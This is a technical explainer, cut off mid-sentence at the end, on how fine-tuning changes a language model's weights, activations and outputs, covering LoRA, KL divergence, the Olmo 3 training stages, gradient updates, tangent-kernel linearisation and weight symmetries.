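# What Fine-Tuning Changes in a Language Model: From the Weight Delta to the Change in the Function

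## The model as a function, and the weight delta

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Its weights are the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers begin with pretraining, which trains the network to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words from the web, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning continues training from a model's existing weights, usually on much less data. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant.

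*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B fills in George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was fine-tuned from that base model, answers that Bush was president, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

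Researchers disagree about how much of a model's inner workings change when fine-tuning changes its behaviour. The superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view from 2023, is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a format and a style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found some support for this, but also found that later training can make a particular judgment considerably better or worse. To settle such questions, we need to say precisely what "the change" refers to, starting with the function the weights define.

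### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Write $x$ for the sequence of tokens and $\theta$ for the full list of weights. The model is a function

$$f(x;\theta) = p(\cdot \mid x),$$

whose value is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary (GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 50,257). To write a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and evaluates the function again.

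Most current language models compute $f$ with an architecture called the transformer. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and several thousand in large models. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer has two parts. Attention mixes in information from earlier positions and never from later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. With $h$ for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

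$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attention}(\text{this and earlier positions}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

After the last layer, an output matrix $U$, the unembedding, has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$. The dot product $u_w \cdot h$ at the last position is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(u_{w'} \cdot h)}.$$

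Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to every logit leaves every probability where it was. (These formulas omit layer normalisation, a rescaling of $h$ that most models apply before each part and before the unembedding.)

As Laubrock points out, the answer to a prompt comes from the state at the last position. If a prompt gives a passage and then a question, whatever the model has worked out about the passage can affect the answer only through the later positions, which hold the question and the cue for the answer. Fine-tuning can therefore alter an answer by changing how the model encodes the passage or what information the later positions receive from it.

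### What one neuron adds

An MLP layer is a sum over neurons, several thousand of them in each layer. In the older design, each neuron $i$ has an input direction $k_i$ and an output direction $v_i$, both vectors of length $d$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \varphi(k_i \cdot h).$$

The function $\varphi$ is zero or close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. So the neuron fires when the residual stream points roughly along its input direction $k_i$, and then adds a multiple of its output direction $v_i$ to the stream.

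Most recent models use a gated version with two input directions. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give the formula, which for a single neuron comes to

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot h)\,(k_i \cdot h),$$

with $g_i$ as the extra "gate" direction and $\sigma$ again a function that is small for negative inputs. The gate complicates the simple picture in a way that is easy to forget. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The same neuron may add its output direction in one context and subtract it in another.

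A direction in a space of several thousand dimensions means nothing to a human reader, but there is a cheap way to attach words to it. The unembedding matrix accepts any vector of length $d$, wherever it comes from. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring how transformers store facts, applies it to the residual stream at intermediate layers: multiply by the unembedding, sort the scores, and look at the top tokens. The same works for a neuron's output direction. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what such a score means. Reading the stream as a distribution over tokens, a neuron with activation $a_i$ multiplies the weight of token $w$ by

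$$\exp(a_i \, u_w \cdot v_i)$$

before the softmax normalises everything. The text determines $a_i$. The score $u_w \cdot v_i$ depends on the weights alone, so anyone with the model file can compute it without running the model on any text.

Geva and colleagues tested how readable the results are by asking graduate students in language processing to look for patterns among the 30 top-scoring tokens of randomly sampled output directions. Some patterns were plain. One GPT-2 direction had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had relative pronouns. The students could assign 37% of GPT-2's top tokens to some concept, well above the 16% for random vectors with matching statistics, but most of the tokens remained unexplained. In a second model, trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%.

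Part of the reason is that a typical neuron serves several unrelated purposes. Avrahamy and colleagues built a method that splits a neuron's weights into separate readable directions. A simpler alternative, which repeatedly takes the top tokens and masks them, did no better than chance in their tests on Gemma 2. They also tracked how concentrated the scores are on a few tokens during the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, and found that this concentration develops mostly in the middle and final layers. A token list from an early layer is less reliable, because many more layers transform the vector before the unembedding multiplies it.

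### The weight delta

Fine-tuning takes weights $\theta$ and returns weights $\theta'$. The weight delta is the difference,

$$\Delta\theta = \theta' - \theta,$$

and $\Delta W = W' - W$ is the part of it that belongs to a single matrix. Ordinary fine-tuning puts nothing beside the old network: no extra module, and no list of rules for the software to consult before it answers. The tuned model runs the same layers in the same order, with altered numbers in them. (A small exception is that developers sometimes add tokens to the vocabulary, for instance to mark off calls to a tool, and the weights for those tokens have no trained counterpart in the base model.)

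In a neuron, a change to $k_i$ alters when it fires, and a change to $v_i$ alters what it writes. In a toy example, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, "tea" and "coal". One neuron of the older kind has input direction $k = (1, 0)$, and its output direction adds 2 to the logit of "tea" and 0 to the logit of "coal" per unit of activation. The function $\varphi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. For a text that gives $h = (1, 2)$, the activation is 1, so the neuron adds 2 to the logit of "tea". If the two logits are otherwise equal, "tea" gets a probability of 0.88.

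Suppose fine-tuning changes $k$ to $(1, 0.1)$. The activation rises to 1.2, the logit of "tea" rises by 0.4, and its probability rises to 0.92. On a different text, with $h = (1, 0)$, the activation is 1 before and after, so the same delta changes nothing. The effect of a delta therefore depends on the text, even though the delta itself is fixed once training ends.

Some methods restrict the form a delta may take. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns and trains two thin matrices instead:

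$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

Here $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. The rank $r$ is small, often between 8 and 64. Rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output, so a LoRA delta with $r = 16$ can change a layer's output along at most 16 independent directions across all inputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at this rank trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. During training, $BA$ runs as a side path next to $W$. Afterwards the user can add the scaled product into $W$, which leaves a network with the original architecture and a weight delta of rank at most $r$.

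### Weights, activations, outputs

When people say that fine-tuning changed a model a little or a lot, they may mean its weights, its internal activations or its outputs. These are separate quantities, and evidence about one can mislead badly about another.

The change in the weights is $\Delta\theta$, which takes only subtraction to compute. The change in the activations is the difference between the old and new models' internal vectors at the same layer and position, on the same text. In the miniature, it is the change from 1 to 1.2. A layer's activations can change even if its own weights don't, because changes in earlier layers can alter its input.

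For the outputs, the basic quantity is the log-ratio. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, which is the product of the next-token probabilities along $y$. With $\pi$ for the tuned model and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model, the frozen model from which a training run measures its distance,

$$\text{log-ratio}(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

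The log-ratio of a response is positive if fine-tuning made the response more likely, and it is the sum of the log-ratios of the response's tokens. In the miniature, with the untuned model as reference, the log-ratio is 0.04 for "tea" and −0.36 for "coal". The unlikely token, "coal", moved much further on this scale because it lost about 30% of its probability.

Averaging the log-ratio over responses that the tuned model itself would give yields the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

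$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the miniature it is 0.0068. People often call it a distance, but Lambert notes that it is not a true metric. Swapping the two models gives 0.0076, because the average then runs over the reference model's responses. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ averages over the tuned model's responses, so a response that the tuned model has nearly stopped giving hardly counts, even if the reference model gave it often.

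Of the three kinds of change, one can be large while another is zero. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both $k_i$ and $v_i$ in a gated neuron leaves its output unchanged. The delta for each vector would be twice as long as the vector itself, but the function would be the same. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a flip, but the example shows that the size of a functional change can't be inferred from the size of a delta alone.

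Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers a great deal when the relevant information can be read from its activations both before and after. Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell true statements from false ones, including negated statements. Their accuracy was at or near ceiling in every model he tested. Several base models still answered badly when asked directly whether a statement was true, while their fine-tuned versions answered well. The probes show that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model's later layers use it.

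### The stages, and where each delta starts

A delta is defined relative to a starting checkpoint (saved set of weights), which must be specified because developers usually fine-tune a model more than once. All training after pretraining is called post-training, and current open recipes mostly combine three methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers supply a good response $y^\star$ to each prompt and train the model to raise its probability, by minimising

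$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}).$$

This is the pretraining objective again, applied to chosen responses.

Preference-based fine-tuning uses pairs of responses, one marked as better. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to give the better response a higher score. They then train the language model to maximize this score minus a penalty proportional to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on the pairs with a classification loss built from the log-ratios of $\pi$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

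In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem and a program checks the result, for example by comparing a final number with the correct answer or running tests on code. RLVR doesn't use a model of anyone's preferences.

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example of a training recipe because its data, code and intermediate checkpoints are public (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The models have 7 or 32 billion weights and come in three branches. Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.

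| Delta | Starts from | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | Base | Think SFT |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | Think DPO |
| Think RL | Think DPO | Think (final) |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | Instruct SFT |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
| Instruct RL | Instruct DPO | Instruct (final) |
| RL-Zero | Base | RL-Zero |

The Instruct SFT row is the most likely to cause mistakes. Ettinger and colleagues started Instruct SFT from the Think SFT checkpoint because, in a trial run, this warm start raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 3.3 points. The appendix of *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the Instruct models as a chain that begins at the base model. This is a natural way to order the checkpoints, but subtracting the first entry from the second gives the combined weight change from two SFT runs on different data, one of which used data full of reasoning traces.

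The stage names also describe the training only loosely. The Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates, so its delta doesn't come from a single training run. In each Think DPO pair, the preferred response came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, without anyone comparing the two. GPT-4.1 did judge some of the Instruct pairs. Think DPO therefore trains on the contrast between a strong and a weak model, which may or may not resemble what human raters would reward.

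The reinforcement learning stage is also mixed. Programs check the mathematics, code and instruction-following, but another language model grades the general chat responses. The Think RL delta is therefore not a pure RLVR delta, and the mathematics and code runs of RL-Zero are cleaner examples. Ettinger and colleagues also left the KL penalty out of this stage, as has become common, so no term in the loss kept the final model close to its starting point, though one can still measure the distance between them.

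Over a chain of stages, weight deltas simply add up:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{final}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}} = \Delta\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \Delta\theta_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \Delta\theta_{\mathrm{RL}}.$$

For any fixed response, the log-ratios add up in the same way because the intermediate models cancel. KL divergences do not add up this way, because each one averages over a different model's responses. A small KL divergence at every stage therefore does not guarantee that the final model is close to the base model, and a reported "KL from the reference" covers only the stage that started from that reference.

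## How a weight update becomes a change in outputs

The delta is a difference between weights, and the log-ratio is a difference between outputs. Ordinary matrix arithmetic connects them, and a single matrix already shows most of it. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by $W$, and fine-tuning replaces $W$ with $W+\Delta W$. For the same $h$, the layer now computes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,h = Wh + \Delta W\,h.$$

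The delta adds $\Delta W h$ to the layer's old output. If $\Delta W$ maps $h$ to zero, the output of this layer doesn't change, however large the entries of $\Delta W$ are. The effect of a delta therefore depends on the activations that reach it, which is why the altered neuron in the tea-and-coal miniature changed the prediction for one text but not for the other.

### One step on one example

Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

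$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Write $z = Wh$ for the layer's output and $\delta = \partial L/\partial z$ for the error signal, which lists how much the loss would rise per unit increase in each entry of $z$. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies $h_j$ and adds the result to $z_i$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $\delta_i h_j$. Put together, these derivatives form an outer product, a column vector times a row vector:

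$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta\,h^\top, \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\,h^\top.$$

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, build a method for reading gradients on this identity. Every row of the update is a multiple of the activation $h$, so the update has rank one. Applied to the activation $h'$ from some other text, it gives

$$\Delta W\,h' = -\eta\,(h\cdot h')\,\delta.$$

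For every text, the step shifts the layer's output along the line of $\delta$, and the dot product $h\cdot h'$ sets how far, where $h'$ is that text's activation. The output doesn't shift if $h'$ is at right angles to $h$, and it shifts opposite to the intended direction if $h'$ points the opposite way from $h$.

For a worked example, take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a final state with two dimensions. The output matrix $U$ has the rows $A=(1,0)$, $B=(0,1)$ and $C=(0,0)$. The training text produces $h=(1,0)$, so the logits are $(1,0,0)$ and the probabilities are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. The desired token is B. With the usual loss, minus the log-probability of the desired token, the error signal on the logits is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at B, or $(0.576, -0.788, 0.212)$. A step of size 1 gives

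$$\Delta U = -\begin{pmatrix}0.576\\-0.788\\0.212\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.576&0\\0.788&0\\-0.212&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its effect on three texts, of which only the one in the top row was in the training data, is as follows.

| Activation $h'$ | $h\cdot h'$ | P(B) before | P(B) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.212 | 0.485 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.441 | 0.622 |
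| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

The logits for the text with activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ change by 60% as much as those for the training text, even though the model wasn't trained on that text. The logits for the text with activation $(0,1)$ don't change, because the second column of $\Delta U$ is zero. On the training text, most of B's gain in probability comes from A, previously the most likely output, which falls from 0.576 to 0.337. C also falls slightly.

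Activations in real models tend to overlap. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, trained small language models and found that the intermediate activations had a low stable rank throughout. Stable rank is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part of it that lies along their strongest direction. A low value means that the activations share a few dominant directions, and two vectors with large components along the same direction usually have a sizeable dot product. A training step on one text should therefore move the predictions for many others, although how far it moves them has to be measured.

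### Many positions, two matrices, and Adam

A training example usually has many token positions, and its gradient is the sum of one outer product per position, $\sum_t \delta_t h_t^\top$. Katz and colleagues prove that the rank of this gradient is at most the number of tokens in the example. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an example of 200 tokens, the gradient has rank 200 or less. Training adds up steps on different examples, so the delta for the whole run need not have low rank even if each example's gradient does.

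The same rule shows what a step does to an MLP. Recall that neuron $i$ has an input direction $k_i$, an output direction $v_i$ and an activation $a_i=\varphi(k_i\cdot h)$. With $\delta$ as the error signal at the MLP's output, the chain rule gives

$$\Delta k_i = -\eta\,\varphi'(k_i\cdot h)\,(v_i\cdot\delta)\,h, \qquad \Delta v_i = -\eta\,a_i\,\delta.$$

If a neuron's output direction already points the way that lowers the loss, the update adds a copy of the current activation $h$ to its input direction, and the neuron will then fire more strongly on similar texts. Otherwise, the update subtracts a copy. The output direction of every active neuron moves along $-\delta$, or along $\delta$ if the neuron's activation is negative.

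At the top of the network, $-\delta$ is the unembedding row of the desired token minus the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's current predicted probabilities. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, that vector also passes directly back to every earlier layer, where it forms part of the error signal. Katz and colleagues call the whole process "imprint and shift". In their example, one step edits a model to answer "Paris" after the words "Lionel Messi plays for". When they translate the update of one MLP into vocabulary, the vector imprinted on the input side corresponds to "team", while the output side shifts towards "Paris". Their derivation leaves out layer normalisation and covers one step on one prompt, so it describes only one part of a training run.

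Most developers fine-tune with Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. On the first step, that estimate is just the size of the current gradient, so only the sign of each entry remains. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) modeled early Adam this way in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that training with signs alone worked about as well as Adam on their tasks. For a single position, the update is still an outer product, since the signs of $\delta h^\top$ are the outer product of the signs of $\delta$ and $h$. The effect on another text then grows with $\mathrm{sign}(h)\cdot h'$ instead of $h\cdot h'$. But taking the signs of a sum over many positions usually destroys the low rank.

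### The whole network to first order

Changing all the matrices at once makes exact bookkeeping hopeless, because each layer's delta acts on activations that the earlier deltas have already altered. For a small enough $\Delta\theta$, calculus provides a shortcut. Write $z(x;\theta)$ for the vector of logits after text $x$. Then

$$z(x;\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx z(x;\theta) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta.$$

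The Jacobian $J(x)$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each weight, and its entries are the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, taken at the starting weights. Multiplying $J(x)$ by the weight delta gives a first-order, or linear, approximation of the change in the logits. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the delta's size.

Now let $\Delta\theta$ come from one gradient step on text $x$, with error signal $g$ on the logits there. The change in the logits on another text $x'$ is

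$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\,K(x',x)\,g, \qquad K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^\top.$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a step on one text carries over to another. It is a sum over the network's matrices. For a matrix that acts at a single position, its share is

$$(h'\cdot h)\;D(x')\,D(x)^\top,$$

where $D$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to that matrix's output. Two texts are coupled through a matrix if the activations entering it overlap and if its output influences the logits of both in a similar way. In the three-token example, only $U$ changes, its output is the logits themselves, and $K$ reduces to the number $h'\cdot h$ times the identity matrix.

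One more factor turns changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, gives the formula and credits it to Ren and Sutherland (2024):

$$\Delta\log p(\cdot\mid x') = -\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,g + O(\eta^2), \qquad A(x') = I - \mathbf{1}\,p(\cdot\mid x')^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current predicted probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. Preference losses such as DPO change the error signal $g$ but not the form of $A$ or $K$.

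On the example's training text, the predicted rise in $\log P(B)$ is the squared length of the error signal, $0.576^2+0.788^2+0.212^2 = 1.00$. The true rise is $\log(0.485/0.212) = 0.83$. The logits are exactly linear in $U$ here, so the whole discrepancy comes from the softmax. As B becomes likelier, each further increase in its logit raises its log-probability by less. With a step of 0.1, the prediction is 0.0998 and the true rise is 0.0983, so making the step ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller. In a full network, the logits are also nonlinear in the weights, because of the activation functions, the softmax inside attention and the way layers feed into one another.

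### When the linear picture holds

A single gradient step is usually small enough for this formula to hold, but an expansion taken at the starting weights may no longer describe the model after thousands of steps. Malladi and colleagues give two conditions under which it still does. The first, linearisation, is that the change in the output matches $J(x)\Delta\theta$. The second, fixed features, is that the derivatives in $J$ stay roughly what they were before training. If both hold, the model behaves like a linear model with a fixed kernel, and one can in principle predict how it will train from measurements taken at the start.

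Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays stable during training in infinitely wide networks with suitable random starting weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, which aren't random. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel also stays stable from pretrained weights, for a class of networks that includes transformer decoders, if they are wide enough. We can't tell from such a theorem whether a given model is wide enough.

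Malladi and colleagues tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in masked words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples per class. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank, for instance by adding "It was" and a gap for "great" or "terrible" after a film review. A classifier built from the starting kernel alone reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. On eight of them, fine-tuning consistently met both conditions.

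Those conditions were lenient. A task counted as linear if the linearised model recovered at least half of what fine-tuning gained over the pretrained model. The authors acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by hand.

On a sentiment task with 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier nearly matched fine-tuning, scoring 88.3% against 89.0%. On a task of sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, it scored only 56.0% against 80.3%. The theory in the same paper gives a possible reason. If the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, the model already nearly solves it, so the error signal is small and the weights need to move only a little. A poor prompt forces a larger adaptation. The learning rate also matters. On a news-topic task the kernel did well, but the Adam runs with the best results were not linear, probably because they used larger steps than the task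 needed.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to enforce linearity instead of hoping for it. They add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their starting point $\theta_0$. Write $e_0$ for the size of the model's initial error on the training set, $\ell$ for a limit on how fast the output changes with the weights, and $\ell'$ for a limit on how fast the derivatives change. After training time $t$, they prove

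$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \le 2\ell e_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

$$\text{gap to the linearised model} \le 2\ell^2 e_0\left(\frac{4\ell' e_0}{\lambda}+1\right)\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the pull, the bound on the distance travelled levels off at $2\ell e_0/\lambda$ instead of growing for as long as training lasts. The bound on the gap keeps growing, eventually in proportion to $t$, and as $\lambda$ goes to zero it becomes one that grows with $t^2$. Even a very strong pull doesn't make this bound vanish, because of the "+1", which appears because the pull acts on the fine-tuned model but not on the linearised model in the comparison. The theorem therefore guarantees that the two models stay close only for a limited time, and only if the constants are small.

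The experiments used LoRA with rank 8, again on RoBERTa-base. In CoLA, the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and in SST-2, it classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

| Pull $\lambda$ | CoLA: distance moved | CoLA: gap | CoLA: accuracy | SST-2: distance moved | SST-2: gap | SST-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
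| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong pull toward the pretrained weights brings the fine-tuned model closer to its linearised version, but smaller weight changes don't always mean a closer match. On SST-2, the weights moved almost five times as far with no pull as with $\lambda=1$, yet the model trained with no pull ended up closer to its linearised version. The strongest pull lowered accuracy on CoLA by five points.

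The result is narrower than the paper's title implies. The bounds assume squared loss and plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used cross-entropy (the log-probability loss above) and AdamW. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that the two losses behave alike once predictions are close to their targets, which seems reasonable for easy classification tasks. They also state that their analysis of linearity covers only fine-tuning with the explicit pull on the weights. The KL penalty in RLHF does not replace this pull, because it limits changes to the output distribution but leaves the weights free to move.

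There is less evidence from larger models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tracked the kernel while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B with LoRA on labelled examples of financial sentiment. The kernel changed in size but kept nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the starting kernel above 0.99. They prove that if a kernel changes only in size, training is equivalent to training with a fixed kernel at a faster or slower rate. At a similarity of 0.99, their bound still allows a deviation from this of up to 14% of the largest push the starting kernel could give. The cosine also depends mostly on the kernel's strongest directions, so weaker ones could change considerably with little effect on it.

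RLVR shows a different kind of linearity, in the number of training steps. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of reasoning traces during training. Straight lines fitted them well, with $R^2$ values (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) clustered near 0.8. For example, the probability of "wait" rose steadily, while that of "alternatively" fell. These fits are evidence about linearity in the weights only along the path the run took, not along other deltas from the same starting point.

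On this evidence, the linear approximation is reliable for a single small step and fairly accurate for light supervised tuning on tasks the model can nearly do already. None of these measurements comes from DPO or RLHF, so for a full preference-tuning run, the approximation is best used to suggest hypotheses about which texts' probabilities will change together, which then need to be checked on the real model.

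### Large deltas that do nothing

The natural measure of a delta is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries (for a matrix, the Frobenius norm). Length can badly overstate or understate how much the outputs change. It overstates the effect when a change to one set of weights exactly cancels a change to another, and the paired sign flip in a gated neuron is only one of many such cases.

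Weights can change a lot without changing the model's outputs, and attention is the clearest case. Each attention head scores a pair of positions by the dot product of a query vector, computed with $W_Q$, and a key vector, computed with $W_K$. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that multiplying a head's query weights by $c$ and dividing its key weights by $c$ leaves every logit unchanged. With $c=2$, the delta of $W_Q$ has the same norm as $W_Q$ itself, yet the model's output is the same for every input. The same rescaling works for the value and output matrices, and for a gated MLP neuron when scaling $k_i$ up and $v_i$ down without changing the gate. It also works for the two thin matrices of LoRA, since only their product affects the output.

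Rotations work too. A head adds up value vectors with weights that come from the attention scores, then multiplies the sum by an output matrix. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the fact that a rotation $R$ of the value vectors passes straight through the sum, so the output matrix can undo it:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,(VR)\,(R^\top W_O) = \mathrm{softmax}(S)\,V\,W_O.$$

The architecture limits this freedom. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how, in plain attention, a matching change to the keys can cancel any invertible matrix applied to the queries. However, many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on the token's position. A paired rotation must be compatible with those angles, which according to *GaugeQuant* leaves only separate rotations within two-dimensional planes. Simple rescaling remains possible. In the MLP,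 the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so it blocks general rotations, which would mix neurons.

The loss is constant along these directions, so its gradient has no component along them, and plain gradient descent with small steps barely moves the weights that way. Adam can move them more because it rescales each coordinate separately. A real weight delta could therefore have a large component that doesn't change the outputs, but we can't assume that it does.

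The exact symmetries have a further consequence that is easier to overlook. Two copies of a model that compute the same function can respond differently to the same training step. For a product $BA$ with the factors rescaled to $cB$ and $A/c$, Kim shows that one gradient step changes the product, to first order, by

$$-\eta\,(c^2\,U_A + c^{-2}\,U_B),$$

where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the contributions from updating $A$ and $B$. With $c=2$, one contribution is four times as large as before and the other is a quarter of its former size. The tangent kernel is therefore a property of the weights and not of the function alone. The size of a gradient has the same defect as a measure of importance. Kim rewrote a sentiment classifier in this way, without altering any of its predictions, and then let gradient sizes decide which attention heads to remove. The two versions lost mostly the same heads, differing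 in four of the 22, but one kept 94.8% accuracy and the other fell to 50.9%, which is about chance.

Many deltas are silent without any exact symmetry, simply because the texts at hand don't excite them. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, write this down for a linearised network. For a delta $\tau$, the average squared change in the output over a set of texts is

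$$\tau^\top G\,\tau, \qquad G = \text{average over } x \text{ of } J(x)^\top J(x).$$

Two deltas of equal length can give very different values, depending on how they align with $G$. For a single matrix, the value is large when the delta reads from directions where the activations are strong and writes to directions that affect the output.

In the three-token example, adding 100 to the second entry of row A doesn't change the output for the text $(1,0)$, but it makes A nearly certain for the text $(0,1)$. A delta that has no effect on one test set may have a drastic effect on another, so anyone who claims that a weight change has no effect needs to say on which texts.

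Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, address the same problem in designing a fine-tuning method. LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, and a method that copies the largest parts of the full gradient may use some of them on changes that barely affect the predictions. They instead choose the starting directions by their estimated effect on the outputs, and report faster training and better scores on language-understanding benchmarks.

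### Small deltas that do a lot

A weight delta with tiny entries can still change a layer's output substantially. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) recommends measuring an update by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any vector. It does so because the update from a gradient step on one training example is an outer product of the layer's input activation and the gradient at its output, and this update stretches that same activation by the full spectral norm.

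Two weight deltas with the same Frobenius norm can change a layer's output by very different amounts. Suppose every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes by 1% of the typical weight's size. If the signs of the changes are random, $\Delta Wh$ is about 1% as long as $Wh$. If the signs follow an outer product aligned with $h$, as in Adam's first step on one position, all 4,096 terms in each row's sum have the same sign. $\Delta Wh$ is then $\sqrt{4096}=64$ times as long as in the random case, or about 64% as long as $Wh$. These estimates assume that $h$ has entries of similar magnitude and that $W$ acts on it like a random matrix. Trained weights usually respond more strongly to the activations they receive, which lowers the percentage.

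Changes can also build up from layer to layer. For a stack of layers that each multiply by a matrix, Yang and colleagues write the change in the activation at layer $l$ as

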